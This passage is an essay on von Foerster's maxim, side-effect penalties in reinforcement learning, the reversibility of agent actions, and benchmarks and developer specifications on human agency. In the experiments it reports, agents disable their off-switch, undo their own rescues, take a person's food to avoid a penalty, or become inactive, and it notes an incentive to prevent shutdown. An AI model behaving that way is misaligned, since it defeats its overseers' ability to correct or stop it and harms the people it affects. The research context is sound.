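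Economists call this gain quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning, connected with people's dislike of risk. The town in the example doesn't mind risk and gains only because it can act on what it learns. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If any one of them is missing, the gain of 20 disappears. If the town could restore the valley at no cost, it could build now and change its mind later. If it learned nothing by waiting, waiting would yield 60, the same as building today.

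The argument is simplest when the town must build on all of the valley or none of it. Economists have disagreed about how far it applies when the town can choose how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

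Option value and the number of choices can each change while the other stays the same. Suppose somebody offers to use the valley as a rubbish tip, which would yield 10 whatever the valley turns out to be worth. The town now has three choices instead of two, or 1.6 bits instead of 1, but waiting still yields 80 because building always yields more than the tip. Suppose instead that the town has only its original two choices, but the wild valley has a 90% chance of being worth 100. Preserving it at once yields 90 and waiting yields 96, so waiting adds only 6.

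Calculating option value therefore requires the probabilities and values that the maxim leaves out. Doing without them is an advantage when nobody has them, as with a robot that doesn't know which room a woman wants. When somebody has even rough figures, it makes little sense to ignore them. The calculation also shows when to stop waiting, which the maxim, with its "always", does not. Once the town has learned what the valley is worth, it gains nothing by keeping the decision open.

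### The box in the corner

Designers seldom have such figures for everything a robot might damage on its way to a goal. They can instead subtract a side-effect penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here *s* is the present state, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how much they differ, and the weight β sets how much that difference counts.

The obvious penalty charges an agent for being unable to get back to the baseline. But an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette has then already incurred the full penalty, and has no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging it according to how much it has put out of reach:

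d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* states *x*. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already at *x* and 0 if it can never reach *x*, and it may fall a little with each step needed to get there.

They tested this on a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither push is fully reversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box from where it started. An agent penalized only for irreversibility therefore got the same penalty either way and put the box in the corner, even with the best of the eight penalty weights. An agent with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

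For example, suppose 100 states are reachable at the baseline, ignoring travel time. If pushing the box aside makes 10 of them unreachable and pushing it into the corner makes 60 unreachable, the penalties are 0.1β and 0.6β. If pushing the box aside means taking a longer route that earns 2 fewer points, the agent takes that route whenever β is above 4.

The formula does not count gains, so a new option cannot make up for a lost one. Empowerment and the maxim, by contrast, both depend on a total. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that replaced a dish of sushi with a vase might have as much empowerment as before, although the sushi was gone. Similarly, a developer who fills in a marsh and builds a leisure centre with a dozen activities may have increased the number of choices, but relative reachability would still count everything that required a marsh as lost.

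### Taking away someone's lunch

In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent only has to walk to a goal, and can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. When they used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt. Once somebody eats the sushi, no one can bring about any state that includes it, so the agent avoided a penalty by stopping the person from eating it. A machine that protects options in this way will stop people from using them, much as the copilot with too much weight on empowerment would not let the player land.

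Comparing with inaction solves this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes a problem in a third test, where the object on the belt is a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. In several versions of the experiment, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

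### Random goals and an off-switch

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward and have to correct it. By then the agent may have broken something that the right goal requires. They proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

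R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect under goal *i* if it now took action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The weight λ has the same role as β. Suppose there are three goals, each worth 0.5 if the agent does nothing, and an action would lower the value of one to 0.2. The penalty is then λ × 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2λ.

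The goals needn't include the right one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to make the agent careful. They say this works because damage that hinders one goal tends to hinder many others. The agent also compares each action with doing nothing at that step, rather than with never having acted. Once it has rescued a vase, the baseline includes the rescue, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back in danger.

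They tried several versions of the method on five small grids:

| Method | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves a rescued vase alone | Lets a passing pallet go by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, compared with the start | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
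| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, penalising only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which passes the vase test if travel time doesn't count. Turner and colleagues themselves expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

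The penalty covers gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent can achieve more under most goals if it stays on, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

But the same penalty discourages useful gains. If an action raised all three goals in the example from 0.5 to 0.9, the penalty would be 0.8λ, the same as for lowering them all to 0.1. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising every change can hinder desirable ones. A designer who wanted to follow von Foerster could hardly use such a penalty, because it treats new possibilities as damage. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the step-by-step baseline but penalises only negative changes. That removes the penalty for improvements, but in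 the 2019 experiment the agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch.

### Leaving room for the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a simpler reason to care about side effects, which is that people may want the machine to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore added a bonus for being able to complete a future task that the agent doesn't yet know:

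bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × γⁿ

F(i) is the chance that task *i* comes next, and *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. γ is slightly below 1, so the agent earns less for tasks that take more steps. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

On its own, this bonus brings back the sushi problem, since some future task might need the dish. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the real agent with a hypothetical one that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both would have finished it. If the real agent needs three steps and the idle agent would need five, the credit with γ = 0.9 is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 instead of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The agent gets no credit for a task that would have become impossible anyway, so it has no reason to rescue the sushi from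 the person about to eat it.

In the sushi test, the agent without this comparison took the dish in every episode, and the agent with it never did. In a harder puzzle with three boxes and three coins, an agent with no bonus and an agent rewarded for reversibility each caused three side effects per episode. Computing the new bonus exactly required too much memory in this puzzle, but approximating it with a neural network reduced the side effects to about one per episode.

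Krakovna and colleagues also prove that in a world without chance, no behaviour earns more of this bonus than doing nothing. The method can preserve options but never rewards an agent for adding any. A robot designed this way would leave the woman's two open doors open but would have no reason to unlock the others unless somebody gave it that task.

They also disagreed with Turner and colleagues about the baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the step-by-step comparison, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to turn back. If it compares with never having acted, it closes the door. This is offsetting too, since the agent undoes its own earlier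 act, but here everybody would want it to.

People therefore want the agent to undo only what it did as a means, such as opening the door, and not what the task was for, such as saving the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact, so that it loses reward if it breaks the vase later. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear end state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent shutdown. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

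Doing nothing can also be dangerous. At almost any point on a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a robot driver judged against this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody has to define such a baseline separately for each kind of machine.

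Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty on impact needs some value judgement. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one whose waste is a lot of oxygen. If it found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, the penalty would discourage that too. Changing the weight of the penalty does not help, because the penalty measures the wrong thing.

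The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and put every other goal out of reach, so the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing. When λ was above 1, it never finished. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language models by replacing the other goals with scores from several overseers, and adjust the weight automatically as mistakes occur.

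### A robot with a master key

All three methods measure what the machine can still do. Suppose the robot in the hallway carries a master key and locks every door behind it. It can still enter all four rooms, only slightly more slowly, so it receives almost no penalty, even though the woman can no longer enter any of them. If it damages its own charging station, it may receive a large penalty although she has lost nothing.

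*Be Considerate* (2021) noted that the bonus for future tasks depends on the agent's own ability to complete them, and Heitzig and Potham make the same objection to relative reachability and attainable utility. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats it while developing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI might care for people as a mother cares for her child. The paper proposes ruling out acts that would harm whoever receives the care, then choosing among the rest according to the child's own objective.

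How much this objection matters depends on what the machine might damage. A vase the robot breaks is broken for everyone, so the robot's reach is a reasonable proxy for hers. It is a poor proxy when the damage involves keys, money, passwords or legal rights, which one party can have when another doesn't. These are also the things an AI system with access to someone's accounts is most likely to affect.

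The human power metric avoids this fault because it estimates what people could attain. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham described its treatment of goals as a compromise between reachability and attainable utility. The metric could also serve as a rule for a robot with some other job, requiring it to keep human power at or above its starting level. Heitzig and Potham warn that this may be impossible, for instance if one of the people has an illness that gets worse whatever the robot does. The rule could avoid this problem by requiring only that people end up with no less power than if the robot had done nothing, but that would bring back the question of what doing nothing means.

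### An undo button for software agents

The experiments of 2018 to 2020 used small grids. In 2026 many researchers were asking the same questions about language-model agents that edit files, send messages and change databases. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers what happens when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. Some of the agent's actions changed nothing, some can be reversed exactly, some can only be compensated for with extra effort, and some are permanent. If a fifth of the actions in a task belong to the last two kinds, about ten of an agent's first 50 steps will be hard or impossible to undo. Changing this requires better tools or a plan that leaves the irreversible steps until last, because a better model or prompt cannot do it.

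*POLAR* (2026) gives each proposed action a graded score for reversibility instead of a yes or no. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, and a program asks a person before the agent takes any action in the upper three. An action counts as exactly reversible only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message that the agent deletes after people have read it fails the last condition, even if there is a backup.

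Of the 536 tools they classified, they placed 333 in the class that needs no undoing and 115 in the most irreversible one. These labels are only drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, he kept 75 and raised 67 to a higher class. They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and their program would have asked a person before each of those actions. A simpler rule, which asked before anything that writes data, would have caught 18. The program did better only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it asked only nine more questions than the simpler rule, but each asked about 1,900.

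Their most interesting results show that going back to the starting state can destroy options that other people have created in the meantime, which is an everyday example of the problem with the starting baseline. Suppose an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the agent restores its saved copy. The file is back to its starting state, but the colleague's paragraph is gone. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. A program that merged the versions of a file kept both people's work when they had changed different paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to sort out.

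Learning can close options as well. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where merely reading something removes a change they may still need to make. For example, a sealed auction might let bidders revise their offers only until they look at the others. In the valley, information arrives by itself and has no downside, so it is always better to have it before deciding. An agent that has learned to gather all the information it can before acting will do badly where looking is itself an irreversible act.

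Training an agent to avoid harmful actions may not teach it what to do instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small agents on examples of mistakes. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

### Waiting with advanced AI

Some people apply the argument about the valley to AI as a whole. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A government can lift a ban, but perhaps nobody could recall a system that had escaped human control. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect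 for a long time before it does anything that settles its future for good.

Such an argument must meet the three conditions for option value. Few people would deny that the effects of advanced AI are uncertain or that some of them might be permanent. The remaining condition, learning, is the easiest to forget. A pause during which nobody finds out how to make AI safer, or whether it is already safe enough, is like delaying the decision about the valley when no new information is expected. It may still postpone a disaster, but it doesn't improve the eventual decision.

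Delay can also close options. While the town waits, a neighbouring town might dam the river and flood the valley, leaving it worthless for either purpose. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting yields 80 × (1 − q), which is better than building at once only if *q* is below a quarter. A country or company that holds back alone faces a similar risk, because a less careful competitor may make the irreversible decision for everyone. People who die during the wait from diseases that better AI would have cured lose all their options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delaying technology could prevent an enormous number of future lives, but he concluded that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a long delay.

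Option value is therefore a stronger argument for a pause that most developers join and use for research than for one developer's decision to stop. How long such a pause should last depends on how fast people would learn, how likely others are to break the agreement and how much people would lose by waiting. People disagree widely about all three, and counting choices would not settle any of these disagreements.

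## Judging whether a design satisfies the maxim

Suppose a company asks an inspector to certify that its coding assistant "increases the number of choices". The inspector cannot start testing yet, because von Foerster's sentence leaves at least seven questions open, and the same product can pass or fail depending on how someone settles them.

### One function and seven settings

Suppose Mira, a programmer at a city library, needs a function that merges duplicate records of the same member. Most of it is routine, but sometimes the two records have different addresses. The function could then keep the newer address, keep both, or ask a librarian. One assistant writes the whole function and has it keep the newer address. Another, like those that Ellis and colleagues trained, writes the routine part and stops at the code for handling different addresses.

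| What the inspector must settle | Writing the whole function does better if | Stopping does better if |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a choice | what counts is everything Mira could do with the time she saves | what counts is the decisions she makes herself |
| Whose choices count | members count, and the assistant's rule suits them better than Mira's would | members count, and Mira knows that many of them have two homes |
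| The measure | it is a beginner's chance of getting a function that works | it is how much Mira's own decision affects the result |
| The horizon | it ends this afternoon | it lasts until Mira has to repair the function herself |
| The baseline | Mira already has an assistant that writes whole functions, so stopping takes a service away | she has no assistant, so stopping saves her some typing and leaves her the decision |
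| Adding people up | beginners' losses weigh heavily | every bit counts equally and most users are experienced |
| The weight against other aims | Mira's time matters more than the decision | the decision matters more than her time |

Changing the measure alone can change the result. The two assistants tie on ordinary empowerment because Mira can edit a finished function, so she can reach all three rules with either assistant, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Effective empowerment depends on what she actually does. If she keeps the assistant's rule nine times in ten and otherwise picks each of the other two equally often, her decision carries only 0.57 bits. If she starts from a gap and picks each of the three rules equally often, it carries the full 1.58 bits.

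The human power metric depends on how likely the programmer is to get each rule working if she wants it. Suppose an experienced programmer can fill the gap with any of the three rules nine times in ten. If she starts from the finished function instead, the newer-address rule already works, and she can switch to either of the others eight times in ten. With *z* = 2, her power is log₂ (3 × 0.9²) ≈ 1.28 bits with the gap and log₂ (1 + 2 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.19 bits with the finished function. A beginner who succeeds only half the time at either task has −0.42 bits with the gap and 0.58 with the finished function. By this metric, leaving the gap is slightly better for the experienced programmer but much worse for the beginner.

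Now suppose the company has 95 experienced customers and 5 beginners. An inspector who adds up their bits gets 119.6 for stopping and 115.9 for writing the whole function, so stopping is better. Heitzig and Potham's rule with *a* = 1 adds up people's lack of power instead, so a lower total is better. It gives 45.8 for stopping and 45.0 for writing the whole function, which reverses the ranking. Both margins are small, but the inspector must still either grant or refuse the certificate.

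Even if everyone agreed on all this, someone would still have to weigh choices against other good things. If stopping takes ten minutes of Mira's time and gives her about one bit of effective empowerment, the inspector must decide whether the bit is worth more than the time, and nobody knows how to value a bit.

A third assistant could write the whole function, put the address rule in a labelled setting at the top, and tell Mira about the three possibilities. It would save her nearly as much time and leave her the decision, so it does well in most rows of the table. But if it had left the rule blank instead of listing options, Mira might have thought of a fourth, such as writing to the member.

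A testable certificate would have to be much longer than the advertisement. It might state that, over one working day, experienced programmers' own decisions have more effect on what their programs do when they use the product than when they use no assistant. A competitor could disprove this claim if it were false.

### When the score rises and choices do not

Once the inspector has picked a measure, the company has a reason to raise the score in the cheapest way. Several signs would suggest that it has done so:

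- Mira makes more decisions, but the finished programs behave exactly as before. The assistant may be asking her to name variables.
- Nearly everyone ends up with whatever the assistant proposes. The inspector can test this by having it propose the newer address to half the users, picked at random, and both addresses to the rest. If each half mostly keeps the rule it saw, people are not deciding much. The quality of the advice cannot explain this, since the two groups got opposite advice.
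- When the company switches the assistant off for a day, people can do less than they could before they had it.
- The assistant stops to ask about things that Mira has already told it. This hands back a decision that she had finished making.
- People rate the product highly in the evening and undo its work the following week.

The test with the switch is the most demanding, and an inspector should not always insist on it. Most people who use a calculator have become worse at long division, and few of them mind. Losing a skill matters more if Mira can no longer judge whether the function does what the library needs.

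### Six behaviours and 3,000 invented requests

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something close to this in language models. Their benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench*, tests whether assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting on their surroundings. They chose six behaviours that should support agency. A language model wrote thousands of requests from imaginary users and rated their quality, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones for each behaviour. A second model graded the replies of 25 assistants, starting each reply at ten points and deducting some for every fault on a list.

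| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than about money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | writes a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | asks the assistant to make a major life decision, and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
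| Encouraging learning | asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | asks the assistant to become, say, a romantic partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Twelve older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. Newer models were not always better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% for social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at going along with a user's unusual values. Anyone who wants a single verdict from these results has to decide how much each behaviour counts.

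The benchmark also rewards some behaviour that a simple count of choices would penalise. For example, a chatbot earns points for declining to be the partner of a lonely person who wants this, although that person then has one option fewer. Von Foerster's hope that people would take responsibility gives some support to rewarding chatbots for leaving decisions to the user, but less to rewarding them for maintaining social boundaries.

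In Mira's case, an assistant that asked which address rule she wanted would score well. One that wrote the function with a labelled setting might lose points, because Sturgeon and colleagues generally treat a question as more supportive than a range of material for the user to sort through. They acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a quick answer based on a guess.

To check the grading, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's grades scored 0.58 against the people's average rating, while a single person's ratings scored only 0.32 against the average of the others, so the model is a reasonable substitute for one human rater. The low agreement among people suggests that they either rated in a hurry or have different ideas of what supports agency. If their ideas differ, a better grader would not help.

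Each test consists of one English request and one reply, so it cannot show what happens to somebody who uses an assistant for months. The models tested are also out of date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5, one of the newest, from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as targets. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% for clarifying questions, but its score dropped when they added almost anything to the request, even a word limit, so a developer could train a model to ask questions in the test's format without making it ask them elsewhere.

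### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* examines what people actually do, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

In the study, a person is disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A prisoner can be empowered under this definition despite having few options, and a lie can disempower a millionaire who has many. The study therefore covers whether people understand their options and choose according to their own values, which every count of options leaves out. It does not measure how many options people have.

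A conversation seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or a divine mission. Signs that people had actually acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, the first would amount to 76,000 conversations daily.

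Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, it was below 1%. This low rate does not show that coding assistants are harmless, because the rating guide puts help with technical tasks at the lowest level, and the researchers count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see, judge or act well. In their example, sailors who have GPS are not disempowered by forgetting how to steer by the stars. But if Mira cares about members with two homes and the finished function silently drops one address, she has acted against her values by the study's definition. The raters would probably still have given the conversation the lowest rating because it was a technical task.

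Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the most useful finding for an inspector, because it means that a company citing customer satisfaction as proof of empowerment may be citing evidence of the opposite. The potential for disempowerment also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models or the people leaving ratings had changed.

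The study covers only one company's product, and the raters were also Claude models. Their ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test of agreement because the scale has only four levels. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

Neither project compares people who had an assistant with similar people who did not, so neither can show that an assistant increased or reduced anyone's choices. Someone judging the designs would want a trial that randomly assigned programmers to one of the two coding assistants and tested them months later, with and without the assistant.

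### What developers promise

Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should treat people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closest to the maxim, since it includes the aim to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. The same sentence mentions people's ability to use and customise the tool, so the promise is partly about what users can make ChatGPT do. That part is fairly easy to check, because OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority and prefers to put as many as possible at the lowest level, where even a hint from the user overrides them. Anyone can count the instructions at each level and test whether a hint works. OpenAI gives the example of code, where users can change the default for whether the model explains a program or simply delivers it.

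OpenAI's rules on irreversible steps are more concrete. In September 2025 OpenAI added that an agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. An inspector could test this by giving an agent a full disk and old files that it can either delete or archive. The record of its actions would show which it chose, and its message to the user would show whether it disclosed any deletion.

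A year later, OpenAI rebuilt the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists human agency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new wording is closer to von Foerster's concern with responsibility, but it is harder to check, because no single reply shows whether Mira will choose better next month, while a product test can show whether she can change the settings.

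Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. An inspector would need examples where agency conflicts with something else users want, such as speed. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The 2025 version carried a similar notice, so if a model fails a test, the company can reply that the document describes an aim.

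OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time that does the user no good. This promise is about motives, and although outsiders can measure how long people use the model, they cannot see what the company was aiming for when it trained it.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude considers wrong, Claude may object but should try to fix it that way. An inspector can easily test this by asking for a few bad fixes. Askell and Carlsmith also accept any reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and give the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not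 want to learn how to write it. This would let Claude write Mira's whole function unless she had said she wanted to improve. The rule on reliance is much harder to test, because somebody would have to ask Mira what she endorses after she has reflected.

Askell and Carlsmith admit that judgement is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than fixed rules. They prefer rules when mistakes would be severe enough to make predictability critical, which is a good argument for a fixed rule about deleting files. They also write that humanity must avoid irrecoverable mistakes in the transition to powerful AI, but an inspector cannot test an individual product against that standard.

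Two outside criticisms of Claude's constitution are relevant to checking a design. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution gives little information about how Anthropic uses it in training. An inspector who finds a fault also needs to know whom to report it to, and Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that the document's talk of constitutions and virtue may obscure who has the power to shape the model and who is accountable for it.

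Promises about stopping a model are easier to test. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to comply when Anthropic asks it to pause, and to voice any disagreement instead of ignoring the request. An inspector could ask Anthropic to send such a request in the middle of a task. But a company's control over a model doesn't guarantee choices for its users, who may have no say in what it writes even if the company can stop it at any moment.

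### A rule that fits opposite designs

Two rival companies could sell the two coding assistants, and both could claim to follow von Foerster's maxim. If both assistants satisfy the maxim, it is hard to see how it guides the design of either.

This charge is largely right but slightly overstated. An assistant that wrote the function, hid the address rule and locked the file would fail the maxim under almost any combination of the seven settings. But most people would object to such a product without having heard of von Foerster. The maxim is least helpful in the cases where designers need the most help, when every design adds some choices and removes others.

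The maxim's defenders reply that von Foerster, who came to prefer the first-person wording, never meant it as a test for products. They see it as a question designers ask themselves, and argue that writing it into a specification would turn it into the kind of moral code he rejected.

Pangaro uses the maxim in roughly this way in his graduate design courses. He reports that students have named von Foerster's Paris address as their favourite paper year after year. He draws two questions from it: whether our ways of designing can lead to products that offer more choices, and whether our designs can let people design more of their own choices. The second question could well lead a student to the labelled setting, or to a control that lets Mira decide when the assistant should stop. This suggests that the maxim can help people think of designs they would otherwise have missed. The course evaluations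 are weak evidence that it leads to better products, because they show what students enjoyed reading, and Pangaro does not compare these students with others who read something else.

Pangaro also tells a story suggesting that von Foerster did not want to exclude measurement. Von Foerster thought the saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts was meaningless. He turned it into a claim about measurement, that measuring the whole gives a larger result than measuring each part separately and adding up the figures. Pangaro concludes that our responsibility lies in the measures we choose. By that standard, the maxim has the same fault as the original saying, because it calls for increasing the number of choices without specifying how to count them.

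Other cyberneticians responded to the maxim by writing more maxims. *Imperatives*, a blog post, reproduces a list by Larry Richards that includes five by Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised the measure of agreement that Sturgeon and colleagues used. Three of them would help the inspector:

- His social imperative is "When communicating, preserve or open new possibilities for others." It settles whose possibilities matter and when. It also lets a design pass if it merely preserves possibilities, so nobody has to keep adding more.
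- His ethical imperative asks people to grant others at least the capabilities they themselves use in imagining those others. A designer who was able to pick an address rule should assume that Mira can pick one too, which favours stopping or the labelled setting.
- His empirical imperative is to invent as many alternatives as possible and then act on them, to find out which are viable. The number of alternatives matters at the start, but trying them out decides which ones last.

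None of these imperatives supplies a measure or a way to aggregate across people, but each rules out more than von Foerster's does. Richards then added his own, "If you seek the new, compose asynchronicity", which is harder to apply to a coding assistant than the earlier ones. Sweeting remarks that the ideas in the Paris address have been easier to quote than to extend, and the growing list of imperatives tends to support this.

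The defenders' worry about moral codes needs a better answer than a list of settings, and Sweeting supplies part of one. He argues that adopting an ethical framework makes a question decidable only by moving the undecidable part to the choice of framework. The inspector can work out whether the assistant passes, but whoever picked the seven settings remains responsible for them. If that person publishes and signs the settings, the specification is still an "I shall". It becomes a way to escape responsibility only if the company hides behind it and tells the library that the product passed.

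If designers ask only themselves whether a design increases people's choices, Mira cannot know whether anyone at the company asked the question or how they answered it. This problem is worse when the product reaches millions of people. If the company publishes its settings, she can at least object that it counted the minutes she saved but left out the library's members.
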